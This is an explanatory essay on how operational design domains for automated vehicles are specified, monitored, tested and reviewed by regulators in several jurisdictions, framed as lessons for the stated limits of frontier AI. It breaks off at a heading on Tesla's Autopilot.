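# Stated limits of use for frontier AI and the lessons of automated driving

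## How a driving domain is specified and how a vehicle stays inside it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather, hours of the day and kinds of traffic, for which engineers have designed an automated driving system. Engineers declare these conditions in writing, but a computer in the car must also be able to check them, because the system has to detect when it is about to leave the domain and respond safely.

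### From a list of attributes to a set of permitted values

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), written for BSI, the British standards body, gives engineers a shared vocabulary to start from. It sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever does not move, such as road types, lane widths, tunnels and toll plazas. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself, chiefly its speed. Each group is divided into narrower categories until an engineer can measure them. Heavy rain, for instance, is 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour, and whoever writes the domain must also state the period and area over which that rate is averaged, since a shower can vary over tens of metres. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night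 less than 1. The bands for snow are based on how far a person can see, because a meaningful snowfall rate is hard to measure.

BSI's specification, PAS 1883, also had a rule meant to make vague descriptions more demanding for the maker. A maker could describe the domain at any level of detail, but one who used a broad term had to answer for everything it covered. For example, "motorways" included those with active traffic management and those without.

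The international standard, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023), has the same three top-level groups and adds rules for writing the definition. Statements include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another condition. A human must be able to read the statements, and the boundaries must be objective. BSI (2025) has since revised PAS 1883 into a guide to using the ISO standard.

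ISO also distinguishes three terms that people tend to confuse. The ODD is a specification of the system. The target operational domain is the place where someone intends to deploy the system, including everything in it. The current operational domain is what surrounds the car at a given moment. A car stays inside its ODD as long as its current operational domain lies within the ODD. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributed numerous misunderstandings to ambiguous terms in earlier definitions and proposed a formal definition instead.

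The underlying mathematics is simple. Let x be a full description of the conditions at one moment: road type, speed, rainfall and so on. The domain is then

D = {x : C₁(x) and C₂(x) and … and Cₘ(x)}

where each C is a condition that is either true or false. A single false condition puts x outside. Some conditions concern one attribute and others tie several together. Khastgir's example is a system with a top speed of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain, which is a condition on the pair (speed, rain).

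To run such a check, a computer needs the domain in a format it can parse. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and tool vendors, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard for this purpose in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write the domain in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for simulation scenarios, and convert between the three. ASAM acknowledged in an earlier concept paper that no list of attributes can cover everything in the world. A description can still be complete relative to its list if it marks every listed attribute as either inside or outside the domain.

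*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a design paper from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, explains how to treat things that a definition doesn't list. If the definition lists what it allows, anything unlisted is outside the domain. If it lists what it forbids, an unlisted item is inside, provided the vocabulary has a word for it; otherwise, its status is undefined. The paper calls these styles restrictive and permissive, though it swaps the labels a paragraph later. Adding a new kind of junction to the vocabulary means that every definition written as a list of prohibitions now permits it, although no engineer designed for it.

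### A published domain, worked through

Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT is a highway system at Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. While it is on, the car does all the driving, and the person in the driver's seat may watch a film but must take over when asked. The *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the manual for American owners, sets out when the system will work. The table sorts the main conditions by subject.

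| Subject | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Approved divided highway, at least two lanes, lane markings | Tunnel or construction site ahead; lane too narrow |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph (65 km/h) | Anything faster |
| Traffic | A vehicle ahead, neither too near nor too far | Accident or obstacle; pedestrians on or near the lane; emergency vehicle with siren or lights on |
| Weather and light | Daylight, dry, not too cold | Darkness, precipitation, low temperatures |
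| Car | Clean sensors, working data connection, enough washer fluid, hood and trunk closed, wipers on automatic | Roof rack, towing, folded mirrors, high beams |
| Person | Head and both eyes visible to the driver camera | Very dark or polarized sunglasses |

Suppose a car is following a truck at 30 mph on an approved freeway, at two in the afternoon on a dry day, and all other conditions are met. Then x is in D, the lamps on the steering wheel buttons turn white, and the driver may switch the system on. A single change, such as speeding up to 45 mph or approaching a tunnel, puts the car outside D. The car may well be outside D too if the driver puts on polarized sunglasses, even though the road hasn't changed. The last two rows of the table are about the car and its occupant, which ISO treats in an annex as "operational design conditions", a wider idea than the ODD proper.

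The published description of the domain is less precise than ISO's call for objective boundaries implies. The manual's list gives no numerical limits for rain or cold. The permit from the California DMV, the state's motor vehicle regulator, excludes heavy rain and heavy fog, while the manual warns of precipitation in general. A driver in light drizzle can't tell from these texts whether the car is inside its domain, because only the software's thresholds determine that. The domain also varies by country. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz has approval for the same system at up to 95 km/h.

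Tight limits made Level 3 systems hard to sell. BMW's worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes and cost 6,000 euros extra. BMW dropped it from the 2026 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz had already shelved its own system, DRIVE PILOT, in favour of Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz's technology chief conceded that Level 3 had been of limited practical use and said the company planned to go straight to Level 4, which needs no human to take over, as 凤凰网 reported in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

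### Noticing the edge and handing over

Some limits of a driving domain are fixed in place and can be mapped in advance. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), the company's safety self-assessment, describes a geofence drawn in a high-definition map. The car locates itself on that map in two independent ways, by satellite positioning with live corrections and by comparing signs, poles and guardrails stored in the map with what its sensors detect. Rain, ice and temporary construction sites can't be mapped beforehand, so the car has dedicated sensors for them. It also monitors how well its ordinary sensors are performing, because the company reasons that anything that impairs them also impairs the driving.

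As the car approaches a mapped limit, the lights on the steering wheel turn from turquoise to yellow and a display counts down the distance. If the driver does nothing, the lights turn red, a warning tone sounds and the car signals the driver to take over. The tones quicken and the seat belt tightens. After at most ten seconds without a response, the car brakes briefly as a last warning, switches on its hazard lights and stops. It then sets the parking brake, unlocks its doors and, if it can, places an emergency call.

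During a ten-second handover, a car travels about 180 metres at 65 km/h and more than 260 metres at 95 km/h. This hardly matters for a tunnel, because the map lets the car request the handover early. A sudden downpour can't be anticipated this way, and the car may have to drive outside its domain for those seconds, so even a system with a strict boundary needs some competence beyond it. Mercedes-Benz's design therefore does not rely on the person to deal with an urgent hazard, and the car keeps its emergency braking and steering throughout the handover.

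The end state is usually called a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip can't go on. Mercedes-Benz's self-assessment uses the term only for a state the human reaches, for example by steering onto the shoulder, and calls the stop the car makes on its own a "controlled stop". DRIVE PILOT cannot change lanes by itself, so if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car stops in its highway lane. This is safer than continuing to move with nobody in charge, but still not very safe.

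Detection can also fail. The Catapult paper points out that any monitor has its own design specification and may miss an event outside it. The paper's example is an asteroid landing on the highway, which no sensible regulator would expect a car to recognise as a breach of its domain. According to the DRIVE PILOT manual, in rare cases the system may not react to contact from another road user, and then it may not ask for a takeover either.

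Part of the Catapult's remedy is to change how domains are written. For Level 4 vehicles, which have no human to fall back on, it proposes that a domain should contain only conditions the vehicle can predict before it commits to driving in them. "Urban roads in daylight" meets this test, but "Highways, but with nobody overtaking" does not, since another driver can overtake at any moment. DRIVE PILOT's exclusion of pedestrians near the lane would probably fail too, and Mercedes-Benz can use it only because a person sits at the wheel, ready to take over.

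Although ISO 34503 is detailed, it does not cover requirements for monitoring. It calls for makers to define the edge of the domain objectively and to build in a fallback, but it does not specify how well the car must detect that edge. Whether anyone checks the car's detection before sale depends on each country's approval rules.

### Tests, and the combinations nobody tried

Engineers also use the domain description to design tests. Under ISO's process, they analyse the ODD, derive a set of test scenarios from it, and then test how the system behaves in them. A scenario adds behaviour to the roads, weather and types of traffic that the domain describes. Mercedes-Benz, for example, designed for emergencies that include a lead vehicle braking hard, a slower one cutting in from the next lane, and a large box appearing in the road. Engineers can give such a scenario a range of gaps and speeds,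 or fix every value and run it. ASAM also wants scenarios at the limits of the ODD's attributes, because those test the fallback as well as the driving. Testing the handover requires people, so Mercedes-Benz put more than a thousand test subjects through driving simulators.

A written domain can include untested combinations of conditions that are easy to miss. Most descriptions list the values of each attribute separately, such as day or night, dry or light rain, and straight or curved, and so include every combination of those values. Suppose the maker has tested wet days and dry nights. The description "day or night, dry or light rain" is accurate about each attribute, but it also includes wet nights, which nobody has driven. Ten attributes with four bands each (an illustrative figure, and modest next to PAS 1883) give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 combinations, and a thousand distinct tests would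 cover less than 0.1% of them. In many of those combinations, one condition surely does not make the other worse, but it is hard to know which. Khastgir, for example, warns developers about heavy rain together with strong wind, a problem that the separate entries for rain and wind do not show.

The format of a specification matters too. A checklist with one line per attribute cannot easily express "motorways, except in rain", so Khastgir recommends running text where conditions depend on each other. But errors can also enter the text. PAS 1883 gives the domain for a real trial in London's Olympic Park in both formats. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the text allows them with no depth limit. Another example in the same annex allows a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a bend with a radius under two millimetres. Presumably the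 limit was meant to apply to curvature, which would allow bends no tighter than 500 metres in radius. If specialists make such mistakes in model examples, ordinary declarations will contain them too.

Limits that combine conditions can also cause developers to miss relevant tests. The Catapult ran a database of scenarios that developers search by domain. If a car cannot turn right at roundabouts, the obvious query excludes every scenario that contains both a right turn and a roundabout. This removes a drive with a right turn at a T-junction followed by a left at a roundabout, which the car is supposed to handle and should be tested on.

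### Drawing the domain from data

One answer is to derive the domain from conditions the system has met instead of writing it by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, takes this approach. It starts from a defect in the simplest method, which is to wrap the recorded points in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If the data form a ring, the hull includes the hole, so the system appears safe in conditions for which no data exist.

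Instead they place a small bell-shaped bump on each recorded condition xᵢ:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The bump has height 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance, and Σᵢ sets how wide it is. They combine the bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two bumps that contribute 0.5 and 0.4 at the same point give it a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold ζ. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. If the developer has examples known to lie outside the domain, the algorithm finds the one with the highest score, shrinks the bump that contributes most to that score, and repeats until every such example scores below a set cap. Finally, it uses recorded conditions it has held back to choose ζ so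 that no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions, say 10%, is wrongly excluded.

On artificial domains with known shapes, the method mostly did well. For a banana-shaped region, its overlap with the true region (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.775, against 0.338 for the convex hull. On a ring, the two scored almost the same, at 0.892 and 0.898, but the hull's errors lay inside the hole, where they matter more.

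The realistic test used the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. More than 99% of the conditions that the method admitted were in the known domain. At the 10% setting, however, it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% guarantee covers only future conditions that resemble the recordings, and the recordings included no states from large parts of the domain. In a separate check, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical part's domain. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method wrongly admitted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given examples from the region to avoid.

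Rejecting half of all valid conditions would be expensive for an uncrewed shuttle, but it is safer than accepting invalid ones. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that the method finds where data are dense, and dense data are not evidence of safety. If a fleet has often driven in thick fog and avoided accidents by luck, the method will include fog in the domain. They have not tested the method on conditions that drift after development or on mislabelled examples. The results also become more sensitive to the settings as the number of attributes grows. In a sparse case with five attributes and a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain never rose above 0.029 with the default bump width but reached 0.591 with a narrower one. Five attributes is few by the standards of PAS 1883. They offer the result as one piece of evidence within a safety case, the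 structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Why the boundary matters as much as the tests

Tests inside the domain, however thorough, measure only one of the two rates that decide how much harm a product does. Suppose people use a system N times, and a share q of those uses falls outside the domain. Let h_in be the average harm per use inside and h_out the average outside. The expected harm is (1 − q)N × h_in from inside plus qN × h_out from outside. Dividing by N gives the overall rate:

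H = (1 − q) × h_in + q × h_out

Suppose, for illustration, that there is 1 harm per million uses inside the domain and 20 per million outside, and that 10% of use is outside. Then H = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per million, nearly three times the rate the tests would show. Outside use accounts for 2.0 of that 2.9, or about 69%. It causes half the harm once q, the share of use outside the domain, reaches h_in / (h_in + h_out), or 1 in 21 here, a little under 5%.

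Halving the share of use outside the domain lowers H more than halving the rate of harm inside it. The first change lowers H from 2.9 to 1.95, while the second, which may take years of engineering, lowers it to 2.45. Even eliminating harm inside the domain would only lower H to 2.0.

A monitor may catch a share d of outside uses and turn them into stops. Stops have their own harm rate, h_stop, because a car standing in a highway lane is also a hazard. The outside term then becomes q × [(1 − d) × h_out + d × h_stop]. If d is 90% and h_stop is 2 harms per million stops, H drops to 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.18 = 1.28.

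Under this formula, a maker can also make its product look safer without reducing harm. Suppose that 10 of the 90 percentage points of inside use happen in rain, at 5 harms per million, and the other 80 at 0.5, which averages out to the same 1 per million. The maker now declares rain outside the domain, but neither the product nor drivers' behavior changes. The inside rate halves to 0.5. Outside use doubles to 20%, at an average of 12.5, so H is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.9, the same as before. For any product with a declared scope, narrowing that scope reduces harm only if something then keeps people from using the product outside it. In practice, nobody knows h_out, because makers test where they expect the product to work.

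## How regulators review the domain a car maker declares

A car maker's declared domain has little legal force until an authority reviews it or penalises a breach. The US federal government lets makers put automated cars on the road and investigates when something goes wrong. California, the European Union, Germany and the United Kingdom require permission first. They differ on who tests the maker's claim, what evidence they require, and what a maker must do to widen its domain later.

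### Self-certification in the United States

American regulators have never approved ordinary car designs before sale. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards and makers certify that their own cars comply. The agency then tests samples, investigates defects and can order recalls. None of its standards covers how well software drives, so a maker has nothing to certify about its automated driving system and no federal duty to declare a domain. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA only "encouraged" companies to define and document one. Most later international documents reused that wording, according to DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate.

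The guidance also invited companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment on twelve topics, including the ODD, the fallback and the methods of validation. Mercedes-Benz's account of its geofence and handover comes from such a report. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can only recommend changes, objected in comments to NHTSA that no company had to submit a report and that NHTSA had no process for judging the ones it received (NTSB, 2021). After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board had asked NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and evaluate them, but by 2021 NHTSA had done neither.

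In its letter, the NTSB most harshly criticised the content of reports to AV TEST, a related programme in which developers volunteer information about their road tests. NHTSA did not evaluate that information either. As a result, the NTSB wrote, developers largely ignored the guidelines, and their reports were "generally devoid of technical and safety-relevant information". The self-assessments can be more informative, as Mercedes-Benz's is, but only when the maker chooses to make them so.

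A compulsory declaration can still be wrong if nobody inspects the vehicle. To import a driverless shuttle for use in Las Vegas, its operator declared to NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take control. After the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day of service in the city, NTSB investigators found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller.

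NHTSA prefers to act after sale partly for a legal reason. Federal standards must be objective, which in practice means that any maker can run the test and get the same result. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants a standard under which a maker "can know with certainty" whether its car complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such a test is hard to write for driving in open traffic. NHTSA can use its defect powers without a standard if there is an unreasonable risk to safety. Its 2016 enforcement bulletin extends that idea to foreseeable misuse. A system that lets drivers give up control but makes no allowance for a distracted driver who must take it back may count as such a risk. The bulletin also calls for a forward-looking analysis, so in principle the agency can act before anyone is injured.

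The NTSB replied that in practice NHTSA does wait for incidents before acting. In 2017 the board had recommended that NHTSA find a way to verify that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions their makers designed them for. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to do so and would use its enforcement powers if it learned of incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". That test misses the main problem, because a system that keeps steering on an unsuitable road is performing as designed if its maker built in no check on the type of road. The NTSB also found that NHTSA's first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, closed in 2017, had not thoroughly examined how drivers used it outside its domain. Later investigations went further and led to a recall.

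Since June 2021 NHTSA has had a better source of warnings in its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is on or shortly after it goes off. The original reporting form included a question about whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, but companies could mark the answer confidential. The reports can show how many crashes happened outside the domain, but they don't include the miles driven there, so nobody can calculate the rate of harm. NHTSA kept the order in its April 2025 framework but promised to trim what companies must report, according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*.

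NHTSA reviews some automated vehicles before they enter service, but only because they lack parts that federal standards require. In July 2026 it exempted Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, from standards written for human drivers. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under added oversight, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. A car with ordinary controls needs no exemption, no matter how much of the driving its software does. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards and expects that makers may then no longer need exemptions. If that happens and nothing replaces the exemption process, robotaxis would lose the only federal review they now get before commercial service.

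### What Washington is drafting

In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. It creates no binding duties (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*), but it commits NHTSA to work on minimum standards for the competence of automated driving systems. The agency is preparing an advance notice to ask for comments before it proposes a rule.

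Morrison hopes to finish the standards before the president's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them, but counting from July 2026, three years would end about six months after the term does. A standard finished on time would probably have to use the consortium's interim results. The standard might also leave the declared domain unchecked, since a test of driving skill only shows how a car behaves in the conditions of the test. To check the domain, NHTSA would need to test whether the car detects the domain's boundary and what it does there.

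The agency is revising its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. It will take comments until 31 July 2027, and the revision may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would go further and make safety cases compulsory. Under the draft that a House committee discussed in January 2026, makers would submit a safety case to NHTSA for every automated driving system but could certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The law would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, and would require NHTSA to write a kind of standard it has never written before. NHTSA would at least have a document to consult after a crash, and a maker would find it harder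 to disown its earlier argument for a particular domain.

The same draft would bar states from regulating vehicles whose safety case is on file, with a possible exception for vehicles already in use. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposed this "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". The objection has merit because the draft could replace a state's review before deployment with a certificate that the maker signs. A subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, and it was still there in June, according to Congress Docket (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

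### California's permits

California requires a permit to deploy a Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicle on public roads (a Level 5 vehicle could drive itself anywhere), and it ties the permit to a domain. The state approved a full revision of its rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new deployment rules, requires a maker to identify its operational design domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. If the maker excludes rain, for example, it must certify that the car is designed to be incapable of driving itself in rain. The maker must also list the weather, traffic and road features that the system cannot handle reliably, explain how the car recognises bad weather, and describe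 what the car does if it ends up outside the domain anyway. Whoever completes these plans and reports must sign them under penalty of perjury.

As part of the evidence, the maker must test on public roads throughout the intended domain. A light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles with a driver in the car and, for a driverless service, another 50,000 without one. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total required before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one.

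These distances can reveal frequent faults but provide little evidence about rare ones. If a car drives n miles without a certain kind of event, the true rate of that event is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n per mile. For 100,000 miles without a crash, that limit is about one crash per 33,000 miles. American traffic causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a maker would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show by mileage alone that its car does at least as well. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same and that the test miles resemble later use. For light vehicles, the rules set no minimum for driving at night, in rain or both.

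The second part is a safety case, which must cover more than mileage can. It must address hardware and software failures, the limits of the intended function, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operation. The DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the case and a description of the evidence, but not necessarily the evidence itself. It may ask for more and consult outside experts. It approves the application once the maker has filed everything required and done enough testing to satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

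After approval, the California DMV can restrict the domain by area, road type, weather or hours without suspending the whole permit. It can suspend a permit at once if the maker has misrepresented safety information, and it used its power to suspend against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Since July 2026, makers of light driverless vehicles must also certify that emergency officials can close an area to those vehicles. Once an official sends a message, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, so a public authority can now change part of the domain while the cars are on the road.

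### Type approval in Europe and at the United Nations

Most countries outside North America use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle's design before sale. A technical service, usually a specialised testing company, examines the vehicle for the authority. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, sets legal limits on the domain, and a maker may declare any domain within them. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version also capped speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h from January 2023. BMW's limits came largely from this regulation. The ten seconds that DRIVE PILOT allows an unresponsive driver is also the minimum the regulation generally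 requires before a car may begin to stop by itself.

Under Regulation 157, the maker also declares how far ahead the car's sensors can detect another road user, which must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h. The technical service then measures the detection distance on a test track, and the car fails if the result is shorter than the declared figure. Other tests include a vehicle cutting in and an obstacle in the lane. Track tests can cover only a few of the conditions in a domain, so the authority also audits the maker's documents on hazards and design.

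Regulators rely much more on documents for vehicles that need no driver. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers shuttles and robotaxis in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the regulation supplements performance requirements and tests with the maker's own documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because the systems are so complex. The approval authority audits the maker's internal procedures for finding and controlling risks, known as its safety management system, and has the vehicle tested.

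The regulation's suggested limit is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the same 3/n rule, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone that it meets this limit. No company can do that before launch, so the maker has to argue from simulation, track tests and analysis, and the authority has to judge whether the argument is sound. The 2022 text limited the harm from a mistaken approval by covering only small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year in the EU.

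The UN has extended this approach worldwide. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which require makers to show through a safety case that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The maker describes the domain, and within it the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The forum's session report, on GlobalAutoRegs, notes that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring.

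The forum issued the same technical requirements in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 provides for type approval with mutual recognition. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined, and lets each country use either type approval or self-certification, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. In the United States, the maker alone could therefore certify a safety case that an authority would audit in Europe. According to Fischer, the US strategy is to win recognition abroad for American self-certification.

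Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A UN workshop on implementation first met on 15 October 2026. Two weeks earlier, the UK had submitted a list of mismatches in Regulation 185, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them. In another paper, the UK raised open questions about what a system should do and record after it leaves its domain. Japan pointed to systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because an assessor can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions. The three papers, all summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggest that two competent authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, which matters when countries accept each other's approvals. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring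 clubs, calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

Monitoring cars in service could correct some of these judgements if it detects warning signs before people are hurt. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on American recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. The warning signs may differ for automated cars, and the Commission plans to extend the analysis to more data.

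Regulators everywhere treat driver assistance more lightly. In Europe it needs type approval, and the UN rules for it refer to defined system boundaries. But under the text on EUR-Lex, the system may fail to recognise some conditions, and the driver is expected to stay in control throughout. A Level 2 boundary therefore depends on the driver's attention even where an authority has approved the system.

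### Approving the streets in Germany

Germany also reviews where the vehicle will operate. Its 2021 autonomous driving law allows Level 4 vehicles to run in regular service within defined operating areas. The maker first applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for a vehicle permit, submitting a description of the system and a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the law's technical requirements. The KBA may test the vehicle or have an expert examine it. Whoever will run the vehicle then applies to the responsible authority, usually at state rather than federal level, for approval of the streets where it will operate.

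In the ISO standard's terms, the KBA reviews the operational design domain and the local authority reviews the target operational domain. The two can differ, because a shuttle that can handle "urban roads up to 50 km/h" in general may still be a bad choice for a particular street with a tram crossing and a school. The local authority may know about the school, but it has little means of checking the vehicle's limits in fog or heavy rain, so for those it relies on the KBA and ultimately on the maker's engineering. Operators must also apply separately for each area, which slows expansion across the country.

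### Authorisation and marketing in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising self-driving vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government announced in 2025 that it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how rigorously officials will test a declared domain.

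The Act also regulates what companies tell the public. Ministers may reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to promote any other vehicle to its users. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve. A second offence, which does not depend on reserved terms, covers commercial communications likely to mislead users into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself without anyone controlling or monitoring it.

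These rules on names address a problem that a review of the vehicle misses. A maker can file a carefully limited domain with the regulator and still sell the car under a name that suggests the system works anywhere. Buyers see the name first, and it may affect how often they use the system outside its limits. US federal vehicle standards contain no comparable rule, but California has pursued Tesla over its marketing under state law on misleading advertising.

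The British restrictions also have a gap. Once a vehicle is authorised for motorways in dry weather, its maker may call it "self-driving" without stating those conditions each time. General consumer law would have to cover any exaggeration about where and when the car drives itself.

### Widening the domain after approval

A maker can change a car's domain overnight with a software update, so the rules for changes matter nearly as much as the first approval. US federal law does not require makers to get permission to widen a domain.

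California DMV lists seven changes that need its approval in advance:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise in top speed of more than 15 mph
- a new geographic area
- removal of a condition listed as restricted
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most light vehicles, the maker must drive another 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain, update its safety case and get the DMV's approval before deploying the change. On speed alone, raising DRIVE PILOT's American limit from 40 mph to the 59 mph (95 km/h) approved in Germany would need a new application, but raising it to 55 mph would not. Yet braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car would need nearly twice the distance to brake from 55 mph as from 40 mph.

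A new version of the driving software is not one of the seven changes, so a maker can replace the software that completed the 100,000 miles and continue under the old permit, as long as the domain stays the same. The rules require makers to validate updates before release, but for most updates the DMV has only the maker's assurance that it did so.

Under type approval, a maker must notify the authority of any change to an approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether the change requires new tests. UN Regulation 156 also requires makers to have an audited process for determining whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. The maker still makes the first assessment, so if it wrongly concludes that an update doesn't affect the approved functions, the authority may never learn of the update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026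 to audit how companies develop and change their AI, partly to avoid approving each updated model again. That would save a great deal of work, but authorities would depend even more on the maker's procedures.

In Germany, operating on new streets requires a new area approval, whatever the software can do. In the UK, the government would have to vary the authorisation before the authorised locations or circumstances could change.

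### How far each regime relies on the maker's word

The table runs from the greatest reliance on the maker to the least, based on whether a public body tests the claim itself and whether it can set limits the maker did not choose. The middle rows are close, and the places of Regulation 185 and the UK rules are provisional because authorities have little or no experience of applying them. If the SELF DRIVE Act passed in the form of the January draft, it would come between the first two rows.

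| Regime | What the maker declares | Who checks, and when | Main evidence | Widening the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nothing compulsory about the domain | NHTSA, after sale | Crash reports and defect investigations | No permission needed |
| California | Domain, restricted conditions, and inability to self-drive outside them | DMV, before deployment | Maker's test miles and description of its safety case | New approval for seven kinds of change |
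| UN Regulation 185 | Domain and safety case | Approval authority, before sale | Audit, tests, monitoring in service | Authority reviews the change |
| UK Act of 2024 (full system due 2027) | Where and when the car can drive itself | Transport secretary, before use | Detailed rules still to come | Varied authorisation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Domain for one of three kinds of service | Approval authority, before sale | Audit, documents and tests | Authority reviews the change |
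| UN Regulation 157 | Domain within limits set by law | Approval authority, before sale | Track tests of declared figures, plus audit | Authority reviews the change; legal limits still apply |
| Germany, Level 4 | Technical capabilities; the operator proposes the streets | KBA for the vehicle, local authority for the area, both before use | Documents, possible tests, review of the streets | New approval for new streets |

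## What self-declared limits produced on the road

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of a driving system whose maker stated where people should use it but let them use it elsewhere. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which the driver has to supervise at all times. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

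### Williston and the limits in the manual

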